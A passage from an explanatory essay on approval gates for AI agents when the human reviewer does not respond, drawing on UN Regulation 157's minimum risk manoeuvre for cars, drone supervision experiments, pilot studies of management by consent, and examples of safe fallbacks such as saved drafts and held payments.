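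Still, this drawback comes from stopping the whole job. A fail-closed gate can instead refuse the one action and let the agent do other work, as auto mode does. Refusing after silence would be much more disruptive, though, if the gate still asked about everything. In OpenAI's example, an absent user would have left all 720 requests unanswered, and a fail-closed default would have blocked the 713 that Auto-review approved along with the seven it refused.

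The switch to auto mode can't separate these causes either, because it removed most of the prompts and most of the waiting at once. A fall in bypassing since August could come from either change, or from people accepting the new default. A better test would randomly assign users to many prompts or few, and within each group have the agent either wait for an answer or treat silence as a no after ten minutes and continue with other work. If bypassing fell mainly with the number of prompts, operators could keep treating silence as a no and ask less often. If it fell mainly when the agent could continue working, they would need to fix the waiting even for gates that rarely trigger a prompt.

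## Cars and drones whose operator does not respond

A coding agent can leave a blocked command until somebody comes back, but a car travelling at 130 km/h can't wait for its driver. UN rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways therefore require the car to slow down and stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, although a stationary car on a motorway is also a danger. Experiments with drones have compared acting only with a person's approval and acting unless the person objects. Neither rule was clearly better, partly because the participants were there to answer.

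### From the request to a standstill

An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver can watch a film on the car's screen but must stay belted in the seat and able to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what happens when the system needs the driver to take over. A later supplement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), dealt with lane changes and engine restarts.

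Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, when it detects unexpected roadworks that it can't handle.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | It shows a warning, adds a sound or vibration, and stops the film. It keeps driving and may slow down. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | It makes the warning stronger and includes something the driver can feel. |
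| 10 seconds at the earliest | It begins to stop and switches on the hazard lights. |
| About 19 seconds | It is stationary, if it started braking at 10 seconds. |

The regulation calls the last stage a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except for brief jolts to rouse the driver. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes nine seconds and 163 metres. If the car doesn't slow in the first ten seconds after the request, it travels 361 metres before braking and stops after about 525 metres in total.

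For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must send the request early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. An AI agent could follow the same rule. If its plan at noon includes deleting a database at midnight, it should ask for permission at noon, while the engineer is awake.

Ten seconds is a minimum, so a manufacturer can give the driver longer where the car can safely keep going. The car can start the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, such as a loss of power. When a collision is imminent, it brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver.

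Once the car has stopped, it can't move off without the driver. The driver must also restart the engine before using the system again, which gives them a small reason to answer the next request.

### Is the driver ready?

The car must monitor its driver all the time, unlike the harness in the online shop example, which could not detect whether the engineer was asleep until the request timed out. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues a takeover request. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds it must issue the takeover request.

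A driver who falls asleep could therefore go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then get 15 seconds of warnings and at least ten seconds of the request before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in that time. The delay is tolerable because the car is still driving itself.

The regulation also prevents a driver from taking over carelessly when they grip the wheel in response to the request. The car hands over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also override the system by steering firmly enough. By contrast, few approval gates for AI agents check anything beyond a key press.

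Drivers vary a lot in how quickly they respond. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Half responded within about four and a half seconds, or six if they had been reading, but the slowest took more than 20. Ten seconds is therefore enough for most drivers, but the car might already have stopped by the time the slowest respond.

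Drivers may take the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver who takes over after five seconds, just before the roadworks, may satisfy the regulation and still steer badly through them. Both studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so response times on real roads may differ.

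### Stopping in a lane of traffic

The manoeuvre can cause a crash if it leaves the car stationary on a motorway. A driver coming up behind at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 163 metres to stop. On a bend or in fog, that driver may not see the stationary car in time.

The first version of the regulation limited the system to 60 km/h and let the car stop in its own lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the negotiations that raised the limit to 130 km/h. Lane changes above 60 km/h were one of the open issues. Under the resulting text, a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. It must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder.

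The car may still stop in a live lane. The road may have no hard shoulder, or traffic may leave no gap to reach it, and the regulation lists the car's own lane among the possible stopping places. Stopping there is probably better than driving into roadworks the car can't handle, but it is much less safe than keeping a database for another night.

Leaving the lane can also do harm. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback after a crash, but doing it safely depended on the taxi detecting where the pedestrian was.

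Regulation 157 requires each car to record the exchanges between the system and the driver. Combined with crash reports, these records could show how often drivers ignore a request and how often a stop leads to a collision.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation on 24 June 2026 that also covers cars with no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to keep monitoring how their cars perform on the road (UN News, 2026). The parallel global rules keep a fallback for cars that still rely on a person. If that person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" (AUTOCRYPT, *The UN GTR for ADS*).

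The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft of the new regulation, which counts as adopted unless enough of them object within six months. NATO also treats silence as agreement when it adopts some of its texts.

### Acting with approval or acting unless someone objects

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, which researchers still use to compare ways of dividing decisions between people and computers. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The main difference between levels 5 and 6 is that if the person doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but carries out its chosen action at level 6.

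| Level | Rule | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The computer suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person | Nobody was asked |

Researchers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". Level 5 is fail-closed, while level 6 is fail-open, like the question timers in coding agents. The scale has no level for a safe fallback, in which the system responds to silence by doing something other than carrying out or withholding the proposed action.

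Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two rules in 2002, with people supervising one, two or four simulated drones. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* that performance was best, and people best understood what the drones were doing, when the computer needed approval. Requiring approval didn't always reduce the workload participants reported. Under fully manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones rose.

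The advantage of approval didn't reappear in the team's next experiment, which used two or four drones and found no significant difference in performance or workload between the approval and veto rules. A follow-up with four drones varied the time allowed for a veto. The two rules again performed about equally, but shorter time limits raised workload and worsened performance.

The results were probably similar because people under the veto rule didn't use it as intended. When the computer announced what it was about to do, they usually carried out the action themselves before the time ran out. In effect they were giving approval, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when somebody stays silent. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that participants either didn't trust the computer's recommendations or weren't evaluating them properly.

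### Four drones and a 30-second veto

In an experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, one person supervised four armed drones with a list of targets to destroy within set times. In three versions, the person had to order each drone to arm and fire. In the fourth, the computer gave the person up to 30 seconds' notice, then armed and fired unless the person vetoed it.

The veto version did best on several measures, but its drones destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. This is the trade-off in the cost formula, since the fail-open rule saved time on ordinary attacks but made the worst error more common. A total score across all targets can hide the increase in that error. The experiment had no version at level 5, where the computer proposes an attack and waits for approval, so it can't show whether requiring approval would have prevented the errors with less delay.

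More help from the computer didn't always improve results. The version with the worst results predicted when the person would be overloaded and suggested delaying particular attacks. People then tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones at once, which overwhelmed them.

In the versions without automatic firing, a drone that reached its target circled there until the person acted, so it could miss its time slot. Circling is a reasonable fallback in safe airspace with plenty of fuel, but a bad one where the enemy can shoot the drone down.

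Mitchell and colleagues also discuss how many drones one person can supervise. Suppose each drone can work alone for a time N and then needs the person's attention for a time I. The simplest estimate of the number is

N/I + 1.

If N is nine minutes and I is three, one person can supervise four drones. But a drone may have to wait because the person is busy with another one (Q), or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help (S). The estimate then becomes

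N/(I + Q + S) + 1.

If these two delays add up to a minute and a half, the number falls from four to three. In the experiment, most of the waiting came from people failing to notice. Stronger warnings like the car's may help more with this kind of delay than a second reviewer, who would mainly shorten the queue.

### Pilots who approved the wrong action

Approval protects people only if the reviewer can recognise a bad request. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in the instruction or in the way the aircraft's computer proposed to carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

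They were most likely to miss a conflict when the computer did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example. On some aircraft, entering a different runway also deletes the altitude limits for the approach, and pilots often don't check for this. The database update in the test of Caper similarly hid an extra action, the deletion of three tables.

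Olson and Sarter didn't test a veto rule, so their results don't show that requiring approval is worse than allowing a veto. A pilot who overlooks a conflict when asked for consent would probably also fail to veto the action. Under a veto rule, the action also goes ahead when the pilot is looking elsewhere.

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies* found a strong preference for automation that can't act without consent, mostly because pilots wanted control. They became more willing to let it act first when they were busy, short of time or doing a less critical task. The last condition fits the cost formula, but the other two are more worrying because a busy pilot is also less likely to notice an action that needs a veto. About 78% of the pilots said automation had surprised them at some point.

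Later drone research deals more with how people work with automation than with the choice between approval and veto. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a US Air Force experiment in which people took longer to plan routes when the computer did more of the work, because they spent time checking its imperfect suggestions. In other experiments, participants did worse when two linked tasks had different levels of automation, and seemed to lose track of which level applied. An agent that sends emails after a minute of silence but waits indefinitely for approval before deleting files could confuse its reviewer in the same way, so each request should state what will happen if nobody answers.

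*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013) found that prompting people more often to consider new plans raised their workload and lowered performance. Together, these experiments give some support for requiring approval where a mistake would be very harmful, provided the requests are few and easy to understand. They provide little evidence about reviewers who are absent.

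### What a safe fallback requires

A safe fallback has to end in a state known in advance to cause little harm. For a car, this usually means standing still on the hard shoulder. How harmful a state is can depend on the circumstances, so designers need to list the exceptions, such as a motorway without a hard shoulder.

The system must also be able to reach that state without the person. A car that needed the driver to steer it to the roadside would have no fallback if the driver fell asleep. An agent that has to pause a job overnight needs both the permission and the password in advance. Under Regulation 157, a car's automated driving system can switch on only if its self-check succeeds and the driver is available.

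Finally, somebody has to test the fallback, including when other things have gone wrong. The regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate the manoeuvre to inspectors in tests on a track and on public roads. An operator can similarly leave a request unanswered on purpose and check that the agent pauses the right job and that the job restarts properly.

A person who arrives late must still be able to take control, as the car's driver can at any point in the manoeuvre. Olson describes what happened in 1994 when the copilot of an Airbus landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched on a mode that made the autopilot climb. The pilots kept trying to land, but the design didn't let them override the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

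Many software actions have a suitable fallback. Instead of emailing a customer, an agent can save the message as a draft. The customer receives nothing, and the engineer can send the draft in the morning. A test should confirm that saving the draft doesn't automatically send it.

An agent that needs to pay a supplier can prepare the payment and hold it. Waiting does little harm if the bill is due next week, but a payment due at midnight might incur a late fee. The operator should test that approving a held payment sends the money only once, and that the agent rechecks the amount if the supplier has corrected the bill.

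Other actions have no such state. Suppose an agent discovers at 3 a.m. that an attacker has stolen an online shop's key for processing card payments. If the agent waits for the engineer, the key stays active and the attacker can use it to steal money. If the agent cancels the key, customers can't pay. No draft or hold would stop the theft while keeping the shop open. The operator would have to create a fallback beforehand, for example by setting up a second key that the agent may switch to without asking.
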